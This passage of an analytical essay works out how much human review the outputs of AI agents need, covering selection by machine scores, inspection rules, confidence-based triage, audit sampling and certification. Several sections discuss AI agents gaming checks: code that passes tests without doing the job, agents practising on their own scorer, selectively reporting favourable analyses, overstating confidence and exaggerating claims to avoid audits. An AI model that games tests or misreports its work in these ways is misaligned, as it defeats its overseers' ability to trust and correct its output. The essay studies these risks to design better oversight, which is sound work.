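Musser points out that the speed-up (α) and the usable fraction (p) are partly the reviewer's choice. Editing weak drafts makes more of them usable but takes longer. If we ignore generation costs, the cost of a usable post is proportional to 1/(α·p), so the approach with the larger α·p is cheaper. Rejecting drafts freely, with α = 8 and p = 20%, gives a product of 1.6. Editing them, with α = 3 and p = 60%, gives 1.8 and is slightly cheaper.

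### Letting a machine score pick the finalists

Except in Weitzman's case, the reviewer has so far had no way to tell unread candidates apart. A machine score can rank all of them for very little money, which makes a large *n* useful even when *k* is small. But the winner's score will usually overstate its quality.

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent error with the same distribution. Half of the variation in scores comes from quality and half from error. A candidate's expected quality is therefore half its score:

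| Candidates (*n*) | Top score | True quality of the top scorer | Best of ten finalists after review | Best of all *n* if every one were reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

(All figures are averages, and the two columns on the right assume accurate reviews.)

The top scorer's true quality rises as *n* grows, but the amount by which its score overstates that quality grows just as fast, from 1.1 to 2.3. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even when the score is unbiased. In this example the error averages zero across all candidates, but picking the highest score tends to select a candidate whose error is large and positive.

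If the errors have the same spread for every candidate, halving the scores to correct for error leaves the ranking unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best choice. The overestimate matters when the principal compares the top scorer with something else. Suppose a human-written design has a known quality of 2. The best of 100 machine-scored candidates looks far better with a score of 3.5, but its quality is only 1.8 on average. If the spread differs between candidates, the ranking can be wrong too. A score of 4 with an error spread of 2 implies an expected quality of 0.8, while a score of 3 with an error spread of 1 implies 1.5.

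Reviewing the highest-scoring candidates recovers most of the quality lost by relying on the score alone. With 100 candidates, choosing the best of the top ten by score gives an average quality of 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for reviewing all 100 and 1.5 for reviewing ten picked at random. A few reviews are often enough. If another review is worthwhile only when it raises expected quality by at least a tenth of a standard deviation, the principal should review about three of the top-scoring candidates, whether the agent generated 100 or 1,000. Without a score, the principal should review six.

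*On the Boundary of Admission Gates (2026)* tested this kind of selection on simulated trading strategies, planting real signals in the data to distinguish real discoveries from lucky ones. When the signals were weak, picking the best performer in the training data chose a false strategy 24% to 59% of the time. Where that rate was 24%, a set of further checks removed the false discoveries but approved a strategy in only 4.7% of the 400 repetitions. Where it was 59%, the checks approved a strategy in only 1.7% of repetitions, about seven in all, which is too few to judge how reliable the approved strategies were.

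When the signals were strong, picking the top performer was wrong at most 1% of the time, and the checks' only effect was to reject good strategies. The checks were statistical tests, so the experiment doesn't measure what a human reviewer would catch. But it suggests that the value of a second check depends on how well the original score separates good candidates from bad ones, and that a strict second check can leave the principal with nothing to use.

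### When the score can go badly wrong

With bell-curve errors, more candidates always help a little. If the errors have a heavier upper tail than quality does, more candidates eventually stop helping. The highest scores then come mostly from extreme errors, and as *n* grows, the expected quality of the top scorer falls back to that of an average candidate. Yano and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with bell curves, when wrong answers had more widely spread scores than correct ones. If quality has the heavier tail, the highest scores come mostly from excellent candidates, and the curse matters less.

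In the same example, suppose one candidate in 100 contains a trick that adds ten points to its score, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job. These candidates are of average quality, 0. With ten candidates, probably none contains a trick, and the top scorer's expected quality is 1.0. With 100, the chance that at least one does is 63%, and expected quality falls to 0.65. With 1,000, a candidate with a trick is almost certain to win, and expected quality is zero.

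A fixed number of reviews may no longer be enough here. Among 100 candidates, one uses the trick on average, so ten reviews would still cover plenty of finalists that don't. Among 1,000, about ten use it, and more than half the time all ten finalists would be among them. The number of reviews would have to grow with *n*, unless the reviewer uses the first few reviews to correct the score. For example, after recognising the trick once, a reviewer could have software search for it in all 1,000 candidates.

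The agent may also learn what the score rewards. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation (2026)* models a journal that automatically screens papers it has no time to review. Good papers pass more often than bad ones as long as authors can't see the checks. But authors who can run the screen themselves can fix whatever it flags without improving the paper's underlying quality. If those fixes are easy enough, every screened paper passes.

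If half of all papers are good, and a screen passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, then 75% of approved papers are good. Once every author fixes the items the screen flags, every paper passes and only 50% of approved papers are good, the same as with no screen. An agent that can run its own scorer thousands of times is in a similar position to these authors, so its principal may want some checks that the agent can't practise on.

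### Many noisy evaluations or a few accurate ones

Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, asks how many accurate evaluations are worth as much as an unlimited supply of noisy ones. In the paper's example, someone looking for a partner can either meet *m* people and choose the most compatible, or let a platform compare AI clones of everyone's personality and choose the closest match. The clones are imprecise, so the closest one may belong to someone quite different from the searcher.

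With a single personality trait, other people are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the searcher is at 0. After *m* meetings, the average distance to the closest person is 1/(m + 1). If its pool is large enough, the platform can find a clone that matches perfectly, but the real person still differs from the searcher. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average distance to that person is about 0.113, and eight meetings give a slightly smaller one. If the standard deviation is 0.5, two meetings are enough to give a smaller average distance than the platform.

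Liang proves that some finite number of meetings beats the platform, however many people are on it. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, the candidate with the highest noisy score keeps getting better as *n* grows. The top scorer of 100 is already about as good as the best of 16 accurately reviewed candidates, and a large enough pool would eventually beat any fixed number of accurate reviews. The results differ because Liang's match quality has a ceiling, since nobody can be closer than a perfect match. Once a few accurate meetings have come close to that ceiling, a bigger pool can add little. A principal should therefore check whether a much better candidate is still possible before generating thousands more.

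Liang's most striking result is that meeting two people produces a better match than searching the platform whenever personality has enough dimensions. The clones' errors add up as traits are added, until the closest match reflects mostly noise. But meeting people also improves the match very little when there are many traits. With 100 traits, a randomly chosen person is at an average distance of 0.990, and the closer of two is at 0.985. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for replacing a large machine search with two interviews.

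The model also assumes that people judge compatibility perfectly when they meet, and that the principal can use only one of the two methods. In practice, the platform could combine them by suggesting ten people to meet, much as a machine score can pick ten finalists.

### Checking only part of each candidate

Review can also take less work if people assess only part of each candidate. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and strength of evidence. An AI system scores all ten, a person assesses only a few, and a statistical model combines the answers to predict the average reviewer score.

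Under their assumptions, an aspect is worth sending to a person if the human judgment varies in ways the AI score doesn't track and that variation helps predict the overall score. A large gap between human and AI scores isn't enough. If an AI system rates every paper's clarity two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the problem without any human help. A person can add much more if the system gives nearly every paper the same score for originality.

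For up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, human input on three of the ten aspects gave predictions almost as accurate as input on all ten, with an average error within 0.013 points. The same three aspects worked for every paper. Choosing aspects only by importance, or only by how much people and the AI system disagreed, did substantially worse.

These numbers probably overstate how well the method works, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing complete reviews, so the three-aspect reviews came from people who had read and reviewed the whole paper. Predicting a reviewer's score is also easier than finding the one paper that turns out to be important.

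Still, the possible saving is large. If a three-aspect check took 30% of the time and were just as accurate, a review in the exponential example would cost $3 instead of $10. The principal would check 33 candidates instead of ten for about the same $100, and the expected value of the best one would rise from $293 to $409.

### When the agent shows only its best results

In all these cases the principal could see the candidates, or at least their scores. An agent may instead run many analyses and show only those that came out well. The principal then needs to know how many the agent ran.

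Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models a researcher who wants an editor to publish a claim. Each test of the claim comes out favourable with probability α if the claim is false and β if it is true, and the researcher chooses which results to submit. Suppose one such claim in ten is true, α is 5%, β is 80%, and the editor requires three favourable tests:

| Tests run | Chance that a false claim yields three favourable tests | Probability that a qualifying claim is true |
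|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 91% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 88% | 11% |

The editor sees the same three results in every row. After 100 tests, they are almost no evidence for the claim, because nearly any claim can produce them. The probability that the claim is true is almost back to the original 10%. *The Certainty Bound (2026)* reaches the same limit for a researcher who tries one analysis after another and reports only a significant one.

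In the correction for the optimiser's curse, the expected quality was half the score. The number of candidates didn't matter because the principal saw all the evidence about the winner, and the other candidates' scores contained no information about it. Here, the hidden tests concern the same claim as the visible ones, so leaving out the failures removes evidence against that claim.

An agent that reported a random half of its failures would preserve much of the value of its successes as evidence. *The Certainty Bound* models a researcher who publishes an unfavourable result with probability *q* and otherwise tries again. With the same α and β, unlimited attempts and a *q* of one half, a favourable report is about nine times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. The ratio would be 16 for an honest single test and one for a researcher who never publishes a failure.

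The editor can also choose the tests. In Sekeres's model, one favourable result from a test picked at random raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 64%, and three raise it to 99.8%, regardless of how many tests the researcher has run. The editor needs a list of reasonable tests that the researcher couldn't tailor to the results, and must pick from it at random only after the claim is submitted. A principal could do the same with an agent by fixing the list of analyses beforehand and rerunning three chosen at random.

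The alternative is to demand more favourable results as testing gets faster, but this quickly becomes impractical. The blogger dyb's *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap* summarises a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres that estimates how many an editor would need. An automated reproduction of an economics paper took 14 minutes, compared with 40 hours for the fastest human reanalysis, which makes testing about 172 times faster. To keep false findings at 5% of those accepted, an editor who used to require 50 favourable checks would need roughly 7,000.

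These figures are second-hand, and the cost ratio comes from a single comparison. The summary describes the 7,000 as an illustration of why counting checks is the wrong approach. But it follows from the table above that a fixed number of favourable results is weaker evidence when the agent can look for more of them.

Easier drafting weakens other signals too. *The Verification Bottleneck (2026)* studies an editor who gives closer scrutiny to submissions with a larger scope. This works when broad submissions are much harder for weak researchers to produce than for strong ones. As drafting gets easier, weaker researchers can produce equally broad submissions, so the editor learns less from a submission's scope about who deserves the reviewer's time.

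Agents can also help expose selective reporting. *When AI Analysts Disagree (2026)* uses them to run reasonable alternatives to the analyses in published papers, and identifies five papers whose claims of robustness the data did not support. It notes that this doesn't prove anyone hid anything, and suggests that authors list the important alternatives they considered and left out, with a brief reason for each. An AI agent could attach such a list automatically, since software can record every analysis as it runs.

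Neither a complete list nor a random audit solves the problem if the agent also chooses the claim. Suppose a false claim has a 1% chance of passing the full set of tests. An agent that tries 100 false claims has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and an auditor who reruns every test on it will find nothing wrong. Sekeres does not solve this wider problem. The principal would have to know about the other 99 claims, or test the one that passed on data the agent has never used.

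## How much review is right when every output will be used?

When every output will be used, as with the replies to 200 customers, the purpose of review is to prevent damage. The principal has to decide what share of outputs to check and how long to spend on each.

### Checking everything or nothing

Factories have long had to decide how many of their suppliers' parts to inspect. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that, under certain conditions, it is cheapest to inspect either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains this *all-or-none rule* using three quantities: the average fraction of defective parts (p), the cost of inspecting one part (k₁), and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part (k₂).

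Inspecting a part costs k₁. Skipping the inspection costs p × k₂ on average. A defective part needs replacing in both cases, so that expense cancels out. The factory should therefore inspect everything if

p > k₁/k₂

and nothing if p is lower.

Suppose checking a customer reply costs $5 and a faulty reply costs the firm $100, so the break-even fault rate is 5%. If 3% of replies are faulty, checking 200 of them costs $1,000 and prevents $600 of damage. With 20,000 replies, both figures are a hundred times larger, and checking still costs more than it saves. If 8% are faulty, the firm should check every reply, however many there are.

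The cheapest choice is to check either every reply or none, because checking half costs half as much as checking them all and prevents half the damage. Each review protects a different customer, so the last is worth as much as the first, whereas in the search for a single best candidate, each review added less than the one before.

The rule assumes that there is only one kind of part, that the factory tests the final product before it leaves, that a product fails that test exactly when the part was defective, and that good replacements are available. An AI system can usually supply a replacement, but a customer reply often gets no later test. The cost of a fault then has to include harm outside the firm, which is harder to estimate than a repair bill.

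Reviewers also miss faults. If they catch only half, the break-even rate in the example doubles to 10%. If the fault rate keeps crossing the break-even rate, it can be worth checking a few outputs from each batch before deciding whether to check the rest.

### Longer reviews for riskier outputs

When outputs differ in risk, the principal can apply the same rule to each one separately. The principal can also choose how long each review lasts. Suppose an output has a fault with probability π, and *r* hours of review reduce that probability to π·e^(−κr), where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds and fixes faults. An escaped error costs *L* and an hour of review costs θ. The expected cost is

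L·π·e^(−κr) + θ·r

A little more review reduces the expected damage at a rate of κ·π·L·e^(−κr), and costs θ. The reviewer should stop when the two are equal, at

r* = (1/κ)·ln(κ·π·L/θ)

If π is below θ/(κL), even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the output should go out unread.

If κ = 2, an hour of review removes 86% of faults. With reviewer hours as the unit, L = 20 and θ = 1 then give a threshold of 2.5%.

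| Risk of a fault | Best review time | Risk left after review | Expected cost with best review | Expected cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| 5% | 21 minutes | 2.5% | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 42 minutes | 2.5% | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 62 minutes | 2.5% | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |
| 40% | 83 minutes | 2.5% | 1.9 hours | 8 hours |

Each doubling of the initial risk adds about 21 minutes of review. Every output that gets any review ends up with the same remaining risk, 2.5%, because below that level another minute isn't worthwhile.

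This formula has the same logarithmic form as the gate model, in which the best share of effort was (1/ψ_A)·ln(χ·n·ψ_A/ψ_Z). In both models, each added unit of effort removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss and takes the same amount of resources.

The two models respond very differently to the number of outputs, though. In the gate model, all the candidates share one coordination burden, so *n* is inside the logarithm, and ten times as many candidates add only 0.58 to the gate share in the earlier example. When every output is used, each has its own possible fault, so ten times as many outputs with the same mix of risks need ten times as many hours of review, and review per output stays the same.

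The exponential also assumes that a long enough review finds any fault. Suppose 30% of faults are invisible to the reviewer, such as an error in a source that the reviewer trusts too. An output with a 10% risk then has a 7% risk of a fault that review could fix, which justifies 31 minutes of review instead of 42. The risk remaining after review is 5.5% instead of 2.5%. The output should get less review even though it remains riskier, because more reading would not find the invisible faults. The principal would need some other protection against them, such as a test or a limit on how the output is used.

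### When the hours run out

A team with a fixed number of hours can use the same formula, but θ now has to be high enough to make the total fit. Economists call this a *shadow price*: the value of the best use that an extra hour would have. (A queue raises it further, because waiting work has a cost of its own.)

Suppose that 60% of a team's outputs have a 1% risk of a fault, 30% have a 5% risk and 10% have a 20% risk. With 40 hours of review a week and the example's other values, the team can give about 190 outputs a week the review times in the table. If the agent starts producing 400 outputs a week, the shadow price of an hour of review rises from 1 to 1.7, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to 4.3%.

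The best response is to take about 16 minutes off every review. Review time falls from 21 minutes to five for outputs with a 5% risk, and from 62 minutes to 46 for those with a 20% risk. Cutting every review by the same percentage would take too much time from the riskiest outputs. If the number of outputs grows further, those with a 5% risk will soon get no review.

### When confidence is a poor guide to risk

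This requires an estimate of π for each output, and the easiest one to get is usually the AI system's own confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model OpenAI has since superseded, inspected finished patches and estimated the chance that each would work. Their average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%.

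Understating the risk does less harm than one might expect, because review time depends on the logarithm of the risk. In the example, the formula gives 71 minutes of review for a stated risk of 27%, and 98 minutes for the true risk of 65%. Using the stated risk raises the expected loss, including review time, by about 12%. Overconfidence does much more harm when it pushes an output below the threshold for review. If an agent claims a 2% risk and the true risk is 20%, nobody reads the output, and the expected loss is 4 hours instead of 1.5.

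If an agent's confidence scores are wrong but still lower for riskier outputs, a team can correct them. If the agent is right only 80% of the time when it says "98% sure", the team can put 80% into the formula. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) takes a roughly similar approach, using confidence to divide GPT-5.5's answers into groups from which people then check a sample. Confidence scores that don't separate good outputs from bad ones can't be corrected this way.

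*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a widely deployed on-device language model had near-maximum confidence whether or not it was right, and that its confident mistakes looked just like its confident correct answers. Comparing several answers to the same question gave a useful warning of mistakes. Cheap generation makes this check affordable, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

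The kind of task also matters. *Does confidence gating work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared confidence with correctness in 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Low confidence was a useful sign of error on question-answering tests but of little use on software engineering tasks. The study is small and both models are fairly old, so newer models may do better.

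Following confidence can even be worse than ignoring it. Suppose a team can check 20 of 100 outputs. The agent is hesitant about 30 of them and confident about the other 70:

| Fault rate when hesitant | Fault rate when confident | Faults caught by checking hesitant outputs | Faults caught by checking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 12% | 1 | 2 |

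(These are averages for hypothetical fault rates, assuming that a check catches any fault.)

The bottom row could describe an agent that habitually hedges on legal questions, which it answers well, but sounds confident when it has misread the instructions. A team that checked only hesitant outputs would find few faults and might conclude that the agent was doing well. If the team moved five of its 20 checks to randomly chosen confident outputs, it would catch about one fewer fault in the top row, but over several weeks it would learn which row described its agent.

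### Faults that many outputs share

The review-time formula treats each output's risk separately, but one misunderstanding can make a whole batch wrong. Suppose an agent prepares 100 invoices, and there is a 2% chance that it has misread a tax rule in all of them. Each invoice's 2% risk is below the 2.5% threshold, so applying the formula to each invoice separately results in no review. Yet the expected damage across the batch is 0.02 × 100 × 20, or 40 hours.

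If reading any one invoice could reveal the mistake, and the team could then correct the whole batch with little effort, the team should apply the formula to the batch instead. With L = 2,000, the formula gives 2.2 hours of review in total, which reduces the expected loss, including review time, from 40 hours to 2.7. Doubling the batch adds only 21 minutes of review, because *n* is inside the logarithm again, as it was in the gate model. How review should grow with output therefore depends a good deal on whether faults are separate or shared.

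Asking a second agent to check an output may not help if both agents have the same blind spot. In one case from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, all four agents predicted that a patch would succeed, including one that had been told to look for problems and still gave it an 85% chance. The patch failed. Four such estimates would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they add little to one another when the agents share a blind spot.

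### When claims decide who gets checked

Agents have a reason to exaggerate if a high claim brings a reward or reduces the chance of an audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a principal who pays *n* agents according to the type each one reports and can conduct only a limited number of audits. If that number is at most β·n, where β is a constant for a given game, every agent reports the highest type. The reports then carry no information, and the principal does best to use every audit on agents that report the highest type.

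When agents respond to the audit rate, an audit budget that used to be adequate can stop working altogether as the number of agents grows. Suppose a false claim gains an agent $10 if nobody audits it and costs the agent $90 if somebody does. Lying is then profitable on average whenever the chance of an audit is below 10%. A principal with 50 audits can deter 400 agents, because each faces a 12.5% chance of an audit even if all of them make the top claim. With 1,000 agents, that chance falls to 5%, and all of them can expect to gain by lying. Under Deming's rule, by contrast, the number of outputs made no difference to the decision.

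An AI system's confidence isn't necessarily strategic in this sense. But a developer would be rewarding the same behaviour if they trained a system to get its work accepted and used its stated confidence to decide what people checked.

### Meeting a reliability target

Many organisations would find it hard to put a price on an uncaught error. They can instead set a reliability target and look for the least review that meets it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a data and AI company, took this approach in *READY or Not*. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Verdicts at or above a chosen confidence level would stand, and a clinician would review the rest.

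If ρ is the share reviewed, *a* the accuracy of the verdicts that stand, and *h* the probability that a reviewed case ends up right, overall reliability is

R = (1 − ρ)·a + ρ·h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h = 90%. They used half of the cases to choose each system's confidence level, aiming five percentage points above the target, and tested that level on the other half. To pass, the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval had to reach the target. They added the margin because a level that only just meets the target on the first half tends to fail on the second.

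Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review despite its slightly lower accuracy because its confidence better indicated which verdicts were wrong.

The formula gives a rough idea of how good that guide was. To reach 81% accuracy (the target plus the margin) with a system that is 72.5% accurate, people would have to review about 49% of cases if the confidence score were useless, and about 9% if it were perfect and sent only wrong verdicts to review. These limits are almost the same for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's confidence score therefore achieved around half of the possible reduction in review, and GPT-5.4's perhaps a fifth.

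The result also depends heavily on the reviewers. If cases go to review at random and there is no margin, the required share is

ρ = (R − a)/(h − a)

To raise a system's accuracy from 72.5% to 76%, reviewers need to check 20% of outputs if they succeed 90% of the time and 47% if they succeed 80% of the time. This modest drop in reviewer accuracy more than doubles the work because each review improves overall accuracy much less.

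The 90% is an assumption, as Chatrath and colleagues make clear, because no clinicians reviewed cases in this study. They point out that the cases sent to review may be harder than average, which would make a constant success rate too optimistic. The assumption also keeps total accuracy from exceeding 90%, however many cases are reviewed, because the verdicts that stood were less than 90% accurate at every confidence level observed. Someone using the method would want to measure *h* first, or at least find the lowest value at which the policy still qualifies, which Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting.

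### Spreading review across kinds of task

The same arithmetic appears in Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical paper on how much work to delegate to AI systems. If an agent succeeds with probability σ and a reviewer fixes a fraction *q* of its failures, the smallest share of outputs that the reviewer can check while reaching reliability R is

ρ = (R − σ)/((1 − σ)·q)

This is the formula for random review again, because a reviewed output succeeds with probability σ + (1 − σ)·q. If the agent is right 55% of the time and the reviewer fixes 65% of failures, reaching a target of 80% requires reviewing 85% of outputs. Reviewing all of them would raise reliability to only 84%. If the reviewer fixed just half of the failures, even reviewing every output would not meet the target.

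Azevedo also gives a rule for dividing work among kinds of task, called *water-filling* after a method for sharing transmission power among communication channels. Each kind of task gets a weight, α, between 0 and 1. The rule minimises the total of α²/√(σ(1 − σ)) while requiring the weighted tasks to deliver enough successes, which leads to

α = (μ/2)·σ·√(σ(1 − σ))

up to a cap for each kind of task. The constant μ is just large enough to meet the delivery requirement. The weight is highest for tasks that the agent gets right 75% of the time:

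| Agent's success rate | Weight, compared with the highest |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 30% |

Azevedo argues that review rarely finds errors in very strong work, and that very weak work needs so much redoing that review adds little. This is plausible as a guide to placing reviewers, but α is defined as the amount of each kind of work that the agent does under oversight, not as hours of review. Taken literally, the rule gives the agent less of the work it gets right 99% of the time than of the work it gets right only half the time. This odd result arises because the chosen cost function grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

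With a fixed budget, the review-time formula is closer to the original idea of water-filling. It reduces every reviewed output to the same level of risk and gives no time to outputs already below that level. It also gives more time to a task with a 50% fault rate than to one with 25%, because it assumes that a reviewer can fix bad work as easily as nearly good work. If some work is so poor that it has to be redone, reviewers should send it back without a long review, and Azevedo's lower weight for weak tasks makes more sense.

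The evidence for Azevedo's theory comes almost entirely from simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory. In one simulation, sending items to the right reviewer and giving priority to the most uncertain ones raised the success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. Azevedo acknowledges that the simulations can't replace a field study, that the simulated agents don't adapt to review, and that the main experiments don't include strong competing methods. The rule has no advantage over treating all tasks alike when the agent is about equally good at everything.

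The paper is more useful on how a team learns what its risks are. Suppose an agent is right two thirds of the time and its reviewer fixes 70% of the failures, so 90% of what the team ships is correct. Azevedo calls this *masking*, because the shipped work makes the agent look 35% better than it is. A team that estimated the agent's fault rate from shipped work would put 10% into the review-time formula instead of 33%. With the earlier example's values, it would spend 42 minutes reviewing each output when 78 would be worthwhile, and about 8% of its outputs would ship with faults instead of 2.5%. Azevedo proposes recording how often outputs are correct both before and after review.

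## How many outputs must be checked to learn how good the rest are?

To measure quality, the principal only needs to check enough outputs to estimate the agent's error rate, and the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many outputs there are.

Suppose 1% of outputs are faulty and a reviewer checks *k* outputs at random. Each check has a 99% chance of finding no fault, so the chance that all *k* find none is 0.99^k, which is 4.9% for 300 checks. If 300 random checks find no fault, the principal can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%, meaning that a rate of 1% or more would produce this result less than one time in 20. In general, if *k* random checks find no fault, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/k, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

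The total number of outputs matters only when the sample is a large part of it:

| Outputs | Clean checks needed for a 1% bound | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 225 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 299 | 0.003% |

Establishing the same bound takes 473 checks if the reviewer finds one fault and 628 if they find two. The principal has to choose one of these tests beforehand, because someone who tries all three in turn and stops at the first success will wrongly pass an agent with a 1% fault rate about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Methods such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) keep the error rate at its stated level no matter how often people look at the results.

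The upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate of the fault rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining a sample that has no faults with what is already known, and warn that using the upper bound to be conservative can backfire. Suppose an established agent has made 60 faults in 3,000 checks, or 2%, and a new one has made none in 30. The new agent's upper bound is nearly 10%, so a cautious principal might keep the old one, even if similar new agents have almost always had fault rates below 1%.

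### Where a small sample isn't enough

A 1% bound on the fault rate allows up to 100 faulty outputs among 10,000 and up to 100,000 among ten million. If the principal cares about the total number of faults, more outputs therefore require more checks. Showing that n outputs contain fewer than 100 faults requires a bound of 100/n, which takes about 3n/100 checks that find no faults, or 3% of all outputs.

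For the same reason, being reasonably confident that a catastrophic fault occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 checks that find no such fault. At 109 minutes per review, the figure from GDPval, 300 checks take 545 hours, and 30,000 would take one person about 27 years of full-time work. Sampling can't provide much reassurance about faults this rare unless each check is very quick.

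A low average fault rate can also hide a category with many faults. If 1% of an agent's outputs are legal letters, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. Every legal letter could be wrong, and the overall fault rate would be only 1% if the other outputs were correct. Setting a separate 1% bound for each of 20 kinds of task takes about 6,000 checks, 300 for each.

The rule of three assumes that each check is an independent draw. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 invoices from ten customers, and the agent gets either all of a customer's invoices right or all of them wrong. The reviewer has in effect made only ten checks, so the upper bound on the error rate is 26% instead of 1%. A convenient sample, such as the first 300 outputs of the month, can also mislead, and no formula can correct for this because nobody knows how the sample differs from the rest.

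When a team changes the model or its instructions, 300 clean checks of the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so each version needs its own checks. The team could instead check ten random outputs every day. If the fault rate jumped to 5%, they would find a fault after two days on average, but if it rose from 0.1% to 1%, finding one would take about ten days.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they notice only half of all faults, 300 checks that find none put an upper bound of 2% on the true fault rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* relies on human checks of a sample and lists errors in human labels and changes in the data among the things it doesn't fully model.

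### Certifying that an agent meets a standard

A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no faults. If its true fault rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without one. A fairer test uses a larger sample and allows a few faults. The size depends on the *margin*, the distance between the agent's true fault rate and the limit. For a limit of 1%, with a 5% chance of passing an agent right at the limit and a 90% chance of passing the agent in question, the approximate numbers are:

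| True fault rate | Margin (percentage points) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 470 |
| 0.25% | 0.75 | 910 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 | 19,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.1 | 81,000 |

In the last two rows, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of checks, because the random error in an estimated fault rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a similar result for organisations deciding which AI answers to release unread. One AI system writes an answer and a second scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer goes out. Otherwise, the first system tries again, up to a limit, and then passes the task to a person. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that various combinations of threshold and limit would release. The organisation then uses a statistical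 test to find the combinations whose error rate is convincingly below its tolerance, and chooses the one that releases the most answers.

Let Δ be the margin, δ the accepted chance of choosing a rule that breaks the standard, and η the accepted chance of automating less than the organisation wanted. With everything else fixed, the number of expert reviews that is sufficient grows in proportion to

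(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)) / Δ²

Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound of the same form. Any procedure that gives both guarantees needs a number of reviews of at least this order, even if it can run the AI systems without limit and choose which answers experts see. The proof compares two situations in which the AI systems behave identically and only the experts' verdicts differ. Generating more output doesn't help distinguish them, and each verdict provides information roughly proportional to Δ².

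In their simulation, with a tolerance of 10%, it took 600 reviews to reach the automation target at least 90% of the time when the margin was five points, and 16,300 when it was one point. The inequality behind the lower bound gives about 105 and 3,070 for the same settings. A better procedure might therefore reduce the reviews by a factor of five or six, but the number needed would still grow with the inverse square of the margin.

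The upper and lower bounds match only in the margin and the two confidence levels. The sufficient number also rises with the number of thresholds under test, and the lower bound doesn't show whether that cost is necessary. It was large in Cho and Sun's case study, which used 8,495 questions about financial reports and a tolerance of 5%. With 1,000 reviews, the method approved nothing in 27 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it released 24% of answers on average, with an error rate of 1.2%. (The reviews were correctness labels from a benchmark, not the verdicts of experts at work.)

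Most of those 5,000 reviews went to testing rules that were too lax. The rule usually selected required a perfect score, which only about a quarter of questions received within ten attempts. If the organisation had decided beforehand to test only that rule, and its true error rate was 1.2%, 132 reviews of the answers that passed it would have been enough about nine times in ten. An organisation could use a few hundred reviews to find a promising rule and then test it alone on fresh answers. The 1.2% comes from three wrong answers among 250, so the saving is uncertain.

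Even 5,000 reviews can be worthwhile for a large workflow. If a review takes a quarter as long as doing the task, as in GDPval, 5,000 reviews take as long as doing 1,250 tasks by hand. A rule that automates 24% of the work saves that much time after about 5,200 further tasks.

Trusting high scores instead worked badly. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 77% of tasks, but 5.7% of those answers were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores met the standard but automated only 1.3% of tasks.

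The guarantee assumes that pilot and later tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, that neither AI system changes, and that the expert's verdict defines what counts as correct. It limits how often released answers are wrong but not how serious the errors are.

### Using human checks to correct a machine score

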